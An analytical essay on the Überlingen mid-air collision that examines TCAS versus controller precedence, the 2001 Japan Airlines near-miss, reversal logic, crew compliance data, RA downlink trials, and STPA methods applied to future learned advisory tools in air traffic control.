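Investigators in Japan were already studying a conflict between controller and TCAS instructions when the Überlingen collision happened. On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing out of Tokyo while another of the airline's aircraft, a DC-10 inbound from South Korea, cruised at 37,000 feet. A trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but gave the instruction to the 747, which had just reached about the same height. TCAS then instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain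 followed the controller's instruction and kept descending, while the DC-10's crew followed TCAS and also descended.

According to Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission, the aircraft met at about 35,600 feet near the coastal city of Yaizu, with 677 people on board. It was mid-afternoon, and the crews could see each other's aircraft. They swerved at the last moment and passed about 135 metres apart. The manoeuvre injured 100 people in the 747, nine of them seriously.

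This case weakens any explanation of Überlingen that rests mainly on the Tupolev crew's limited experience with TCAS. A crew from a large international airline, using different manuals, made the same choice. In both cases, the crew had begun to descend on the controller's instruction before TCAS issued an RA to climb.

An interim report followed in June 2001, a year before Überlingen. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) lists its three recommendations: to review how pilots and controllers communicate, to improve controllers' training, and to study how pilots react to collision warnings. The commission's final report is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after Überlingen. In it, the commission asked ICAO to amend PANS-OPS, its procedures for flight operations, to tell pilots explicitly to comply with an RA, warn them of the danger of manoeuvring against it, and specify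 when they must inform the controller that they are leaving a clearance.

Germany's BFU made a similar recommendation three months later. According to FlightGlobal's summary of the version in the final report, ICAO should require pilots to "obey and follow" RAs until they are clear of the conflict, regardless of any controller's instruction before, during or after the RA. Pilots should never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the RA.

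ICAO changed PANS-OPS in November 2003. *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* quotes the new wording, which requires pilots to follow the RA "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre. ICAO's air traffic management procedures contain a matching rule for controllers. Once a pilot reports an RA, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict", but may still pass on information.

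The controller's duty to stop giving instructions therefore depends on a report from the cockpit. At Überlingen, the controller repeated his instruction seven seconds after the RAs, when neither crew had reported one. Today's wording would still permit him to do so. The 2003 change mainly affects how the crew responds to such an instruction.

### Ask why TCAS should prevail

A rule that crews always obey the controller would also have kept the two aircraft apart at Überlingen, because the collision required one crew to follow the controller and the other to follow TCAS. The need for a common rule therefore doesn't determine which source crews should follow.

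In the passage reproduced in *Investigation Report May 2004*, the BFU argues that TCAS should take precedence because a crew who check an RA with the controller may have too little time left to avoid the other aircraft. It concludes that the only acceptable procedure is to comply with the RA without delay and report the manoeuvre. A controller also has to address the two crews one after the other, and the first instruction at Überlingen took almost eight seconds to say. The TCAS units, by contrast, gave both crews compatible RAs at the same moment.

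TCAS also updates its measurements more often, about once a second, while Zurich's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. In that time, two aircraft closing at 700 knots come 2.3 nautical miles closer, and an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute loses 300 feet. A controller who looks at the screen just before it refreshes may therefore see an aircraft as level when it has already started to climb or descend.

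When two aircraft really are about to collide, the controller's separation of them has already failed, although many RAs sound when the controller has made no mistake. A rule that crews should follow the controller over the RA would make them depend, in the last half-minute, on the protection that had just failed. It would also give them nothing to follow when the controller was silent.

The BFU accepted, as Flight International quotes it, that its rule may require a crew following an RA to depart from the controller's vertical separation instructions and from general right-of-way rules. The BFU thought this acceptable because TCAS is a last line of defence and makes sense only if crews everywhere rely on it.

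### Weigh Ladkin's objections

Ladkin opposed making RAs mandatory, but he did want regulators to remove the contradictions in the old rules, at least region by region, so that any two crews who met would understand the rules the same way. He disagrees with the BFU about whether the common rule should bind a commander who has reason to think that the RA is wrong.

One such reason is a third aircraft. TCAS II resolves conflicts in pairs. Ladkin notes that computer scientists had proved its algorithms correct for two aircraft, and that others had found configurations of several aircraft that pairwise methods cannot resolve. He looked for the smallest case that might fail and was left with one he could not decide:

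1. Aircraft A and B fly towards each other at the same level, while aircraft C descends towards them.
2. TCAS deals with A and B first, telling B to climb and A to descend.
3. It then deals with B and C, telling B to climb faster and C to descend.
4. A and C are now both descending, and C may already be too close to A.

Ladkin did not know whether the logic would separate aircraft A from aircraft C. He argued that it would be remarkable to make manoeuvres compulsory before anyone had shown the algorithms were correct, and unprecedented to take the final decision away from the commander.

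His other case is a threat that the controller can detect but TCAS cannot, such as an aircraft whose transponder has failed. The Tupolev's crew faced no such aircraft, but another crew could.

Conflicts involving three aircraft are rare. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. In more than nine million flight hours, it found 1,084 encounters with an RA, none involving more than two aircraft. A sample of this size cannot exclude a true share of about 0.3 per cent of such encounters, so the data do not show that designers can ignore three-aircraft conflicts.

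Three-aircraft conflicts are rare, and even in one, a commander who rejects the RA needs a better source of instructions. The controller is not obviously a better source. He may know of the third aircraft, but he probably does not know which RAs the other two crews have just received, so his instruction can create the same conflict between instructions as at Überlingen.

Sources should be compared by how often each leads to a collision, not by formal proof, since nobody has proved controllers' or pilots' decisions correct either. Überlingen involved only two aircraft, the case for which the proof existed, but a proof about an algorithm does not protect crews who respond in ways its model leaves out.

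The rule also leaves the commander some discretion. OPSGROUP, an organisation for people who work in flight operations, says ICAO requires crews to follow the RA unless a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall, threatens the aircraft. Ladkin quotes the British regulator as explaining that it wrote "should" instead of "shall" in its own advice to allow for the very few cases in which following an RA would make matters worse. This discretion answers much of Ladkin's concern about authority, but it does not help a crew who cannot tell whether they are in one of those cases.

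Visual contact is a weaker reason for an exception. A 2001 US advisory circular let crews disregard an RA if they had definitely sighted the other aircraft and could assure separation. But crews can identify the wrong aircraft, and the Brazilian guidance in *Aderência às manobras de TCAS/RA* warns them never to assume that the aircraft they see is the one on the TCAS display. Each Überlingen crew saw the right aircraft but could not judge its height from its lights at night.

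On balance the case for the rule is stronger. Ladkin's examples justify narrow exceptions, but not a general freedom to choose between the RA and the controller. He was right that the TCAS logic needed work, since the Boeing's crew did what the rule now requires and their TCAS kept issuing descend advisories until the aircraft collided.

### Explain the missing reversal

A reversal would have told the Boeing to climb while the Tupolev continued down. A reversal was impossible in the Japanese near-collision because both aircraft carried version 6.04a of TCAS II, which could not reverse an RA between two equipped aircraft. Version 7.0 could, but the aircraft at Überlingen never had the 100-foot vertical gap that it required.

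That condition depended on a gap opening if one crew disobeyed. But no gap opens when both aircraft descend at about the same rate, one crew complying and the other not. Ladkin therefore asked for new criteria to cover aircraft closing fast at nearly the same altitude.

Version 7.1 adds a check on whether each aircraft is following its RA. If both aircraft keep climbing or both keep descending, and they remain close in height, TCAS can reverse the RA of the aircraft that is following it. The other aircraft then receives an RA that matches what it is already doing. With this version at Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew would have heard "descend" from both TCAS and the controller.

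A rough estimate of what this could have achieved assumes that the reversal came ten seconds after the first RAs, when 26 seconds remained, the aircraft were at the same height, and the Boeing was descending at 1,500 feet per minute. According to *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, designers expect pilots to respond to a reversal after a delay of 2.5 seconds, with an acceleration of 0.35 g.

- During the delay, the Boeing loses about 60 feet.
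- It needs about 4.4 seconds to change from a descent to a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, and ends that phase at the height where it began it.
- In the remaining 19 seconds, it gains about 480 feet.
- The Tupolev, descending at 1,100 feet per minute, loses about 480 feet over the whole 26 seconds.

The Boeing would have ended about 420 feet higher than it was at the reversal, and the aircraft would have passed about 900 feet apart. A late or gentle response would have reduced that gap considerably.

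EUROCONTROL later estimated how dangerous the fault was. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) uses Überlingen to illustrate it and considers it together with a separate problem, in which crews misread the advisory "adjust vertical speed" and manoeuvred the wrong way. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS Safety Study* (2010) gives these figures for version 7.0:

| Problem | Estimated collisions per flight hour |
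|---|---|
| No reversal, or a late one | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Wrong response to "adjust vertical speed" | 0.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Both | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

For Europe this meant one collision about every three years, with a 95 per cent range of two to five years. The reversal fault accounted for roughly four fifths of the risk. The estimate implies about three such collisions in Europe in the decade to 2010, but Überlingen was the only one. With so few events, the difference could easily be due to chance.

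Version 7.1 addressed both problems, and European rules now require at least that version. In an American comparison, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) found a much smaller average effect than might be expected from the European figures. It calculated a risk ratio, the number of near mid-air collisions with TCAS as a percentage of the number without it. In encounters with aircraft that had no TCAS, the ratio fell from 12.45 per cent with version 7.0 to 12.29 per cent with version 7.1. Where the new version changed the vertical distance between the aircraft, it increased that distance 91 per cent of the time.

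These results are compatible because the European estimate covers only the faults, while the American ratio averages over many encounters in which the faults play no part. The American ratio also leaves out encounters between two equipped aircraft, such as the one at Überlingen. The laboratory still concluded that keeping the old version was riskier than upgrading.

### Add the new unsafe control actions

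As Leveson pointed out, the rule that pilots follow RAs makes not following one an unsafe control action in STPA. Before 2003, a crew who followed the controller's instruction instead could cite documents that supported them. The same decision is now also more dangerous, because the other crew have been trained to expect them to follow the RA.

Under the four types of unsafe control action, a crew can break the rule by doing nothing, manoeuvring in the wrong direction, responding too late, stopping too soon, or responding too weakly or too strongly. These failures differ in their consequences. For example, if the Tupolev had ignored the RA but stayed level, it would still have passed safely above the descending Boeing.

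Airlines must also enforce the rule by training crews to obey an RA that contradicts a controller and checking whether they do. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, training covers the less common RAs, such as those that take an aircraft through the other's altitude, only about 30 per cent of the time. About 5 per cent of pilots involved in events where a crew did not follow an RA reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

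### Measure what crews do

Michalski and Drozdowski measured some of these failures directly in a study for EUROCONTROL. When TCAS issues an RA, the aircraft's transponder can send a message about it to a ground radar. The researchers matched these messages with each aircraft's vertical speed and assessed 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least eight seconds.

The study used two definitions of compliance, which give very different results. Method A compares the vertical speed eight seconds after the resolution advisory (RA) with fixed thresholds in guidance from EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association. By this measure, crews followed 38 per cent of RAs correctly, responded too weakly to 24 per cent and flew in the opposite direction to 34 per cent.

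Method B asks what a pilot could have achieved in the time. It allows five seconds to react, then an acceleration of 0.25 g, with a tolerance of 300 feet per minute. For a "climb" RA, the required vertical speed after eight seconds is the lower of 1,200 feet per minute and this value:

speed at the RA + (3 × 483) − 300

An aircraft that had been flying level would therefore have to be climbing at about 1,150 feet per minute. A response counts as opposite only if the pilot has changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction by more than 300 feet per minute. The Tupolev would have met that definition because its rate of descent increased from 155 feet per minute when the RA sounded to more than 1,100 feet per minute eleven seconds later.

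The next table lists Method B's categories alongside the types of unsafe control action. The last column combines the results for "climb" and "descend" RAs, the kinds issued at Überlingen.

| Response after eight seconds | Unsafe control action | All assessed types | "Climb" and "descend" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the RA | None | 55% | 31% |
| Right direction, but too slow or weak | Mistimed or inadequate | 31% | 39% |
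| No measurable response | Missing | 9% | 23% |
| Opposite direction | Unsafe | 1% | 3% |
| Stronger than required | Excessive | 4% | 3% |

Public discussion has mostly repeated the figures from Method A. OPSGROUP and the controllers' federation IFATCA, in *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, both reported that 34 per cent of aircraft manoeuvred in the wrong direction. That figure is misleading. Most RAs in the sample told crews to level off, typically because the aircraft was approaching its cleared level fast. A pilot who was still climbing 8 seconds later, but more slowly, could be counted as flying the opposite way. For level-off RAs issued to climbing aircraft, the share of opposite responses fell from 42 per cent after 8 seconds to 14 per cent after 16.

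Method B is fairer to pilots, and IATA planned to build it into the safety indicators it gives airlines from 2025. It still shows poor compliance with "climb" and "descend" RAs received in level flight, which matter most here because both aircraft at Überlingen were close to level flight when their RAs sounded. Of 38 aircraft that received such an RA, two followed it properly and 24 showed no measurable response.

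The researchers also report that crews comply more often when the RA continues the direction in which they are already moving. Their figures support this for "climb" RAs, which 40 per cent of climbing crews followed, compared with 25 per cent of descending crews. For "descend" RAs, however, climbing crews complied more often than descending crews, at 43 per cent compared with 37 per cent. The samples are small, so the claim remains uncertain.

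Reversals present a similar difficulty. Among the second RAs that lasted at least eight seconds, only five were reversals, and crews followed two of them correctly. Five cases are too few to establish a rate, but version 7.1's improvement depends on crews following reversals correctly. If the Boeing's crew had received a reversal and hesitated, the new logic would have helped them little.

Poor compliance visibly reduced separation. Among close encounters with a "descend" RA, crews that were compliant under Method A passed the other aircraft with an average vertical gap of 407 feet. The average was 295 feet for crews that responded too weakly and 60 feet for those that went the opposite way. These averages come from four, twelve and two cases, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

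The study's more important limitation for the precedence rule is that it did not investigate why crews failed to comply. Radar recordings do not include what the controller said, so a crew that obeyed a controller against an RA looks the same in these data as a crew that misread the display. The study therefore shows that crews often fly RAs badly, but not how often they break the rule because of a conflicting instruction. Opposite responses were rare under Method B, which suggests that crews seldom repeat the Tupolev crew's choice in full.

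Some aircraft cannot follow the rule. In two weeks of airline traffic, 1.4 per cent of flights reported that TCAS was out of operation for more than five minutes. Another 0.6 per cent flew with it set to give traffic advisories only, probably in most cases because the crew had selected the wrong mode. Another aircraft's TCAS can still issue an RA against these aircraft, but the two units cannot coordinate.

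### Let the autopilot fly the RA

If pilots respond late or weakly, designers can have the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, so that the aircraft begins to climb or descend without any action by the crew. 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist* reports that Airbus did this on its A380 and A350, partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly.

An automatic RA changes what a crew must do to obey the controller. The Tupolev's pilots could break the present rule by continuing a descent they had already begun. With an automatic RA, they would have to take control from an autopilot that was already climbing. The aircraft would fly the coordinated manoeuvre by default, which is a considerable advantage when the crew have only seconds to decide.

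Experimental evidence suggests that the benefit of automatic RAs depends on the manoeuvre. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) report that pilots complied fully in 68 per cent of runs. Automatic RAs raised that share, and a training programme was also effective, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. In climbs that crossed the other aircraft's altitude, however, automation greatly reduced the proportion of time the aircraft complied, possibly because pilots intervened when the autopilot appeared to be taking them towards the other aircraft.

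Under STPA, that intervention would be another unsafe control action. Leveson's warning that software can end a manoeuvre too soon also applies here, and the pilots then have to notice that it has stopped. Even if an autopilot starts following an RA on time, the controller may have heard nothing from the crew and still be telling them to do the opposite.

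## Give the controller the missing feedback

Under the rule, a crew must follow a resolution advisory (RA) when it conflicts with the controller's instruction, but the controller does not know about the conflict until somebody reports the RA. RA downlink would automatically display an aircraft's RA on the controller's screen.

Leveson notes that the designers of TCAS II left this feedback out for technical reasons. In 2001, after an incident in Copenhagen, the Danish Accident Investigation Board recommended considering such feedback. IFALPA, the international airline pilots' federation, asked ICAO in *ACAS Improvements* (2003) for measures that would let controllers recognise an aircraft's RA status. Ladkin proposed automating the announcement, and the BFU recommended developing RA downlink. EUROCONTROL had already begun a feasibility study in 2003, and its *FARADS (Feasibility of ACAS RA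 Downlink Study)* (2007) summarises the results.

### Follow the RA to the screen

TCAS passes each RA to the aircraft's transponder, which can send it to the ground in two ways. A Mode S radar, which addresses each transponder individually, can request the RA and read it from the reply. The transponder can also broadcast the RA unprompted about once a second to separate ground stations, a method called extended squitter. The feasibility study found that Mode S was preferable wherever such radars already existed, and that a network built only for RAs would not justify its cost.

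EUROCONTROL's *Study of Latency of RA Downlink* (2007), carried out by the British research company QinetiQ, breaks the delay into stages. The table gives the study's assumptions for cruising aircraft within range of three Mode S radars, each turning once every eight seconds.

| Stage | Delay |
|---|---|
| TCAS passes the RA to the transponder | 0.1–1 s |
| A radar beam reaches the aircraft and reads the RA | about 2 s on average (calculated) |
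| The radar station processes the message | 0.1–1 s |
| The ground network carries it to the control centre | 0.1–0.3 s |
| The centre prepares it for display | 0.25–1 s |
| The controller notices it | 0.25–1 s |
| The controller understands it | 2–5 s |

QinetiQ simulated five million encounters, drawing a random value for each delay in every encounter. It applied the same method to the present arrangement, in which a controller learns of an RA from a pilot's report, or by seeing an unexpected change of height and asking the crew.

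| How the controller learns of the RA | On the screen (average) | Controller aware (average) | Aware in 95% of encounters within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's report or visible change of height | | 29.0 s | Never reaches 95% |
| Mode S downlink | 4.1 s | 8.2 s | 11.5 s |
| Extended squitter downlink | 2.3 s | 6.5 s | 8.1 s |

The 29-second average excludes the 15 per cent of encounters in which the controller never learns of the RA. According to EUROCONTROL's closing report, Mode S would inform controllers within 9 seconds in 95 per cent of cases, but the latency study's figure of 11.5 seconds for cruising aircraft is the one to use for a case like Überlingen.

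With Mode S, the controller accounts for half of the average delay, and the evidence for that half is the weakest. QinetiQ searched the literature for suitable reaction times and found almost none, so it relied on general data and on the opinions of private pilots and former controllers. It assumed that pilots report an RA in good time in half of all cases, partly because they had done so in six of twelve recorded alerts. The evidence also included the Zurich controller's average time to answer a crew in the 15 minutes before the Überlingen collision, which was 3.6 seconds.

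The 29-second figure is therefore modelled rather than measured. The Boeing's 23 seconds at Überlingen suggest it is about right. Downlink is about 20 seconds faster, so it would still be faster if the 29-second figure were off by several seconds.

### Put the delay into the Überlingen timeline

The following illustration applies QinetiQ's average delays to the night of the collision, although Zurich had no RA downlink and its radars differed from those in the model. The controller began repeating his instruction to descend seven seconds after the RAs.

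| Method | RA on the screen | Controller aware | Compared with the repeated instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode S, displayed at once | 4.1 s after the RAs | 8.2 s | 1.2 s too late |
| Mode S, displayed at the next refresh of a 4.5-second screen | 6.3 s | 10.4 s | 3.4 s too late |
| Extended squitter, displayed at once | 2.3 s | 6.5 s | 0.5 s in time |

With average delays, downlink would have reached the controller at almost exactly the moment he started to speak, but the spread of delays matters more here than the average. If the delays follow a bell curve with the study's averages and 95 per cent limits, he would have understood the RA within seven seconds about one time in four with Mode S and about seven times in ten with extended squitter.

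Zurich's display refreshed at 21:35:00 and not again until 21:35:12, and this gap could have made the result worse. An RA that took more than four seconds to arrive would have missed the first refresh and appeared at the second, nine seconds after the controller began repeating the instruction. A centre with a slow display would need to show RAs as soon as they arrive.

The example also assumes that the controller was looking at the right screen and that the display was working. The maintenance work that disabled the visual short-term conflict alert (STCA) could have disabled a downlink too.

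If the controller had seen the RAs in time and kept silent, no new message from the ground would have competed with the copilot's reminder about the "climb" call, and the frequency would have stayed free for the Boeing's report. The Tupolev crew might still have continued to descend, because his first instruction to do so remained in force.

EUROCONTROL's latency study estimates a much larger benefit than this example suggests. Where there is a real risk of collision between cruising aircraft, it estimates that downlink could prevent 86 per cent of the instructions that controllers give without knowing of an RA, or 92 per cent with extended squitter. The difference comes largely from the model's assumption that a controller is equally likely to give an instruction at any moment of the RA. A controller who has just noticed a conflict will probably speak in the first few seconds, as the Zurich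 controller did, when downlink is least useful. The model also leaves out the STCA, which can prompt a controller to act at about the same time as an RA. Both percentages are probably too high for conflicts that a controller discovers late.

### Consider whether the controller could correct the crew

A controller who learned of the RA only after giving an instruction might still tell the crew to follow the RA. QinetiQ modelled this too, and found that when a pilot was not complying, such a reminder would take effect in time in only 12 per cent of encounters between cruising aircraft and 5 per cent of encounters near airports, where RAs come later.

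These figures are low mainly because the modelled controller waits until the radar shows the aircraft moving the wrong way. The controller at Überlingen would not have had to wait, because a "climb" arrow beside an aircraft he had just told to descend would have shown the contradiction at once. By QinetiQ's averages, he would have taken 8.2 seconds to understand the RA and 4.5 seconds to make a short call, and the pilot would have taken 5.5 seconds to react, so the Tupolev would have begun to respond about 18 seconds before the collision.

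That would have been enough time for a useful climb, but only if the controller had recognised his own instruction as the problem and withdrawn it immediately. It also assumes that he was allowed to intervene, which the rules for RA downlink would have to specify.

### Test the display with controllers

EUROCONTROL first showed RA downlink to controllers in November 2003, using recorded traffic that they could watch but not direct. Most of them said they expected the downlink to make contradictory instructions less likely. Testing this required controllers to handle live simulated traffic.

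EUROCONTROL's *RADE-2A Experimental Report* (2007) describes that test. Twelve controllers from four European centres worked in pairs, one as executive and one as planning controller, and swapped roles between runs. Each pair completed eight runs, for a total of 48, with one RA event in each run. In half of the runs, the screen displayed the RA with an arrow showing its direction. The people playing the pilots reported the RA either at once or only after the conflict was over.

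Controllers gave two instructions to aircraft that were under an RA. Both contradicted the RA, and both came in runs without downlink. This is only weak evidence that downlink helps. If it had made no difference, both instructions would still have fallen in the 24 runs without it about one time in four.

In both cases, the controller was trying to keep an aircraft away from a third one. In one, the pilot had already reported the RA, so the controller had the information that downlink is meant to supply and gave the instruction anyway. Better feedback therefore cannot prevent every such conflict. EUROCONTROL also points out that it had reminded all participants of the ICAO rules beforehand, and that controllers at work may make this mistake more often.

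The other measurements gave a mixed picture:

- After each run, controllers answered ten questions about the RA event. When a pilot's or controller's error had caused the RA, they remembered it significantly better with downlink. When an aircraft had merely approached its cleared level too fast, the display made no difference.
- Aircraft lost separation after the RA in eight runs with downlink and eight without. The display did not help controllers to prevent follow-up conflicts.
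- Controllers gave traffic information in five runs with downlink and twelve without. EUROCONTROL had planned to count such messages as a sign of good performance, but came to doubt this during the experiment, because a radio call can distract a crew that is flying an RA.

EUROCONTROL also tested whether the display would fix controllers' attention on the RA at the expense of other traffic. Pilots elsewhere in the sector made a request just after each conflict ended, and controllers dealt with 67 of 80 requests correctly and promptly, with little difference between the two conditions. The requests may have been too easy to reveal a problem. Controllers handed aircraft over to the next sector somewhat later when downlink accompanied an RA caused by error, though the difference could be due to chance. This difference probably explains why the closing report warns of a possible adverse effect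 on other traffic, while the experiment's summary reports no evidence of one.

EUROCONTROL's *RADE-2T Experimental Report* (2007) describes a smaller trial with four approach controllers, held in January 2006. Aircraft near an airport have to come extremely close before TCAS issues an RA, so the organisers found it hard to trigger RAs without making the traffic unrealistic.

### Decide when responsibility passes

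In the arrangement EUROCONTROL tested, the display only informed the controller. Pilots still had to report the RA by radio, and responsibility for separation passed to them with that report. Most participants wanted to keep the radio report, but they disagreed about when responsibility should pass. Three of the six pairs thought it should still pass with the radio report. Two wanted it to pass with the report or the display, whichever came first, and one wanted it to pass with the display.

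Under the ICAO rule in force at the time, a controller's responsibility ended at yet another point, when an aircraft left its clearance to comply with an RA. A display cannot establish that, because it shows what TCAS has advised but not what the crew has decided to do. The Tupolev would have appeared on the screen with a "climb" arrow while it descended under the controller's clearance. A controller who treated the arrow as the end of his responsibility would have stopped looking after an aircraft that was still following his instructions.

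Transferring responsibility later also has a drawback. If a controller can see an RA but remains responsible until the pilot reports it, he has a duty to separate the aircraft but good reason not to give any instruction. One workable rule would be for the controller to stop giving instructions that affect an aircraft's height as soon as its RA appears, but remain responsible for watching it until the crew reports. That would prevent another instruction like the one from Zurich without assuming that the crew is following the RA. Regulators would still have to decide whether a controller may tell a crew to follow its RA.

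### Weigh the other objections

Many RAs do not require a crew to deviate from its clearance, typically because the aircraft was about to level off anyway. Some participants regarded these as nuisance alerts and feared they would distract controllers or make them pay less attention to serious ones. The memory test supports part of this objection, since downlink brought no benefit in these cases. Pilots could reduce the number of such RAs by climbing and descending more slowly near their cleared level, but some would remain.

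False indications are a harder problem. QinetiQ assumed in its model that there would be none. A safety assessment within the feasibility study listed them among the risks that designers could not easily reduce, along with unnecessary RAs and displays that contradict a pilot's report. A controller who sees a false RA may withhold an instruction that two aircraft need. The assessment still found a net benefit if its safety requirements could be met, but EUROCONTROL acknowledges that this judgement rested on participants' opinions rather than operational data.

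Downlink might also prompt controllers to intervene. One pair in the experiment observed that controllers normally act on a warning but would need training to hold back on this one. QinetiQ notes in a footnote that information early enough to stop an instruction is also early enough to provoke one. The simulation is somewhat reassuring, as no controller instructed an aircraft under an RA while the display was on, and controllers spoke to the crews less often. But 24 runs are too few to rule out a rare mistake.

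### Explain why the case remained undecided

The feasibility study convinced many specialists that downlink would work, but not that centres should install it. According to EUROCONTROL's *RA Downlink Workshop Report*, the 69 people who met in Brussels in May 2006 agreed that downlink had a benefit but also "potential problems and grey areas". EUROCONTROL's advisory groups were more cautious. One wanted controllers' legal responsibility clarified before it would support downlink. Another opposed introducing it early, saying that nobody had worked out the procedures and that the benefits were not clear to everyone. A third objected to a proposed review of ICAO's procedures, which in 2007 contained no provision for using RA downlink in operations.

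The study could not put a number on the benefit because it lacked data on how often controllers contradict RAs and how dangerous the results are. This was a bigger obstacle than the cost of the equipment. Mode S radars could already read RAs, so the expense was in changing each centre's computers and displays. EUROCONTROL then investigated more widely how RAs and the STCA interact, and reported the results in *Performance and safety Aspects of Short-term Conflict Alert* (2010).

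A later European research programme did not settle the matter either. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink on the controller working position* describes simulations at Langen in Germany in 2014. The simulations confirmed that downlink was feasible, but led to no firm conclusion about the best procedure, the display or the contribution to safety, because the simulator could not reproduce authentic RAs. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* describes the programme's monitoring system as mature for recording RAs for later study, but a live connection to a control centre still needed validation and a safety assessment.

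Barry Kirwan, who coordinated safety research at EUROCONTROL's experimental centre, discussed another remedy in Hindsight (2008), in which controllers give only headings once two aircraft are close. This would make the conflict less likely even if the controller did not know about the RA, because TCAS gives only vertical advice and a heading cannot directly contradict it. If the Zurich controller had told the Tupolev to turn, its crew would have heard "climb" from TCAS and nothing about height from the ground.

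Kirwan warns that a turn may separate aircraft more slowly than a climb or descent, that a crew already turning may find an RA hard to fly, and that the turn may bring the aircraft close to others. Controllers would also need to know when to switch to headings, either from fixed criteria or from an STCA that predicts the time to an RA. They would therefore still need better information, but the ground system could supply it before the RA, when they would have more time to use it.

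## Apply the analysis to a learned advisory system

The Überlingen accident is evidence of what can happen when designers add a second source of instructions to a system built around one. It offers little evidence about how learned advisory systems go wrong, because it involved no machine learning and both instructions that the Tupolev's crew received were workable.

Four conditions turned two workable instructions into a collision:

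- Two sources chose manoeuvres for the same conflict.
- Neither source received the other's choice.
- A crew could act on either choice without the other source agreeing to it.
- Too little time remained to sort out the difference by radio.

None of these four conditions depends on how a source makes its choice. A tool trained on past traffic can meet them all, and so can a second person with a radio. Leveson makes the related point that backups engineers add in case a component fails can increase the risk of accidents caused by interactions between components.

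The analogy is weaker when the advice is at fault. After Überlingen, investigators could trace the missing reversal to a written condition. A trained model has no such condition to read, and retraining can change its advice in situations where nobody intended a change. An analyst will not find such faults by examining the control structure, and so also needs to test the model.

### Separate three arrangements

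A control structure does show who receives the tool's advice, and this determines whether the crews have a second source of instructions at all.

Suppose only the controller sees the advice. The crew still receives one instruction, and the controller alone resolves any disagreement with the tool. The controller is then much like the Tupolev's instructor, who heard two instructions and had to choose. But while the instructor followed one plan, the Boeing's crew was already flying its part of the other. Here, the tool sends nothing to either aircraft, so if the controller rejects the advice, no crew is acting on it.

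The risks in this arrangement are a wrong choice, a slow choice and a controller who can no longer judge the advice. Six months before the collision, Daouk (2002) discussed the third risk in *A Human-Centered Approach to Developing Safe Systems*, a thesis on a EUROCONTROL tool that detects conflicts well in advance. Daouk warned against marginalising controllers, who must remain able to monitor traffic, intervene when software fails and take over if it becomes untrustworthy. Daouk also anticipated tools that would suggest flight path changes and perhaps carry them out.

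A tool that sends advice straight to crews, for example over a data link, has the same place in the control structure as TCAS II. The controller and the tool can each direct the same aircraft, so their control overlaps. Showing the advice on the controller's screen would help, but it could arrive after the controller has begun to speak, as an RA downlink could have at Überlingen.

Conflicting plans can also come from two tools. Neighbouring sectors may use products from different suppliers, or different versions of one product. If the two tools respond independently to the same conflict, each may recommend that its own sector's aircraft descend to flight level 330. Both controllers can then accept the advice and put the two aircraft at the same level, without anyone disagreeing with a machine. The same can happen between two aircraft with different tools on board.

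Only the arrangements that advise crews directly or use separate tools reproduce the two independent sources of instructions at Überlingen. Advising the controller can come to resemble them, though. Many control positions have an executive and a planning controller, and if both see the advice and each acts on a different version of it, the disagreement is between two people rather than within one person's thinking.

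### List combinations of actions

Leveson's 2004 version of STPA has no set method for combining the actions of several decision-makers, but three MIT doctoral theses she supervised provide one.

Kip Johnson's *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017) introduced STPA-Coordination and a matching extension of CAST. Analysts using it look for four kinds of flawed coordination and check nine elements that coordination needs, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. Johnson applied the CAST extension to a 2003 friendly-fire incident involving a Patriot missile in Iraq and identified causes and recommendations that the official investigations had not.

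The method distinguishes coordination from communication, as Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) emphasise in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*. The distinction mattered at Überlingen, where the Boeing's commander could hear the controller tell the Tupolev to descend, but hearing the call did not make the controller's plan compatible with the RA. But the extra detail takes time. Pennington and colleagues needed 54 hours to build a computer model of one case, an uncrewed aircraft flying alongside a crewed one.

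Andrew Kopeikin's method, STPA-Teaming, starts from combinations of actions. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, give the basic case of two decision-makers who can each give or withhold two control actions. That makes four yes-or-no choices:

2⁴ = 16 combinations

For each combination, the analyst asks whether it would be hazardous in some situation. A second list covers timing, such as one decision-maker starting an action before the other has finished. Adding a third decision-maker with the same two actions would lengthen the first list from 16 combinations to 64, so Kopeikin begins with abstract combinations, such as "one acts and the other does not", and fills in names only where they matter.

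Kopeikin's thesis *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024) describes this search as covering gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. The four combinations of climbing, descending and staying level that explain Überlingen would appear early in the resulting list.

*A Systems-Theoretic Framework for Safety-Driven Development of System Architectures* (Poh, 2025) applies STPA-Teaming to a planned system for air taxis, in which the ground and the aircraft would share responsibility for resolving conflicts. In one scenario, both sides detect a conflict and choose a manoeuvre at about the same time, before either learns of the other's choice. Poh identifies this as essentially what happened at Überlingen. The analysis also found the opposite failure, in which each side assumes the other will deal with the conflict and neither acts.

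The evidence for these extensions is encouraging but comes from their inventors. Kopeikin's method found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed, and Kip Johnson reports similar gains over an official analysis of drones in shared airspace. Poh knew about Überlingen before starting the analysis, and Leveson also knew about it when she compared STPA with the fault tree. We can't tell from these results how many scenarios an independent analyst would find, or how many of them would matter.

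### Work through an invented tool

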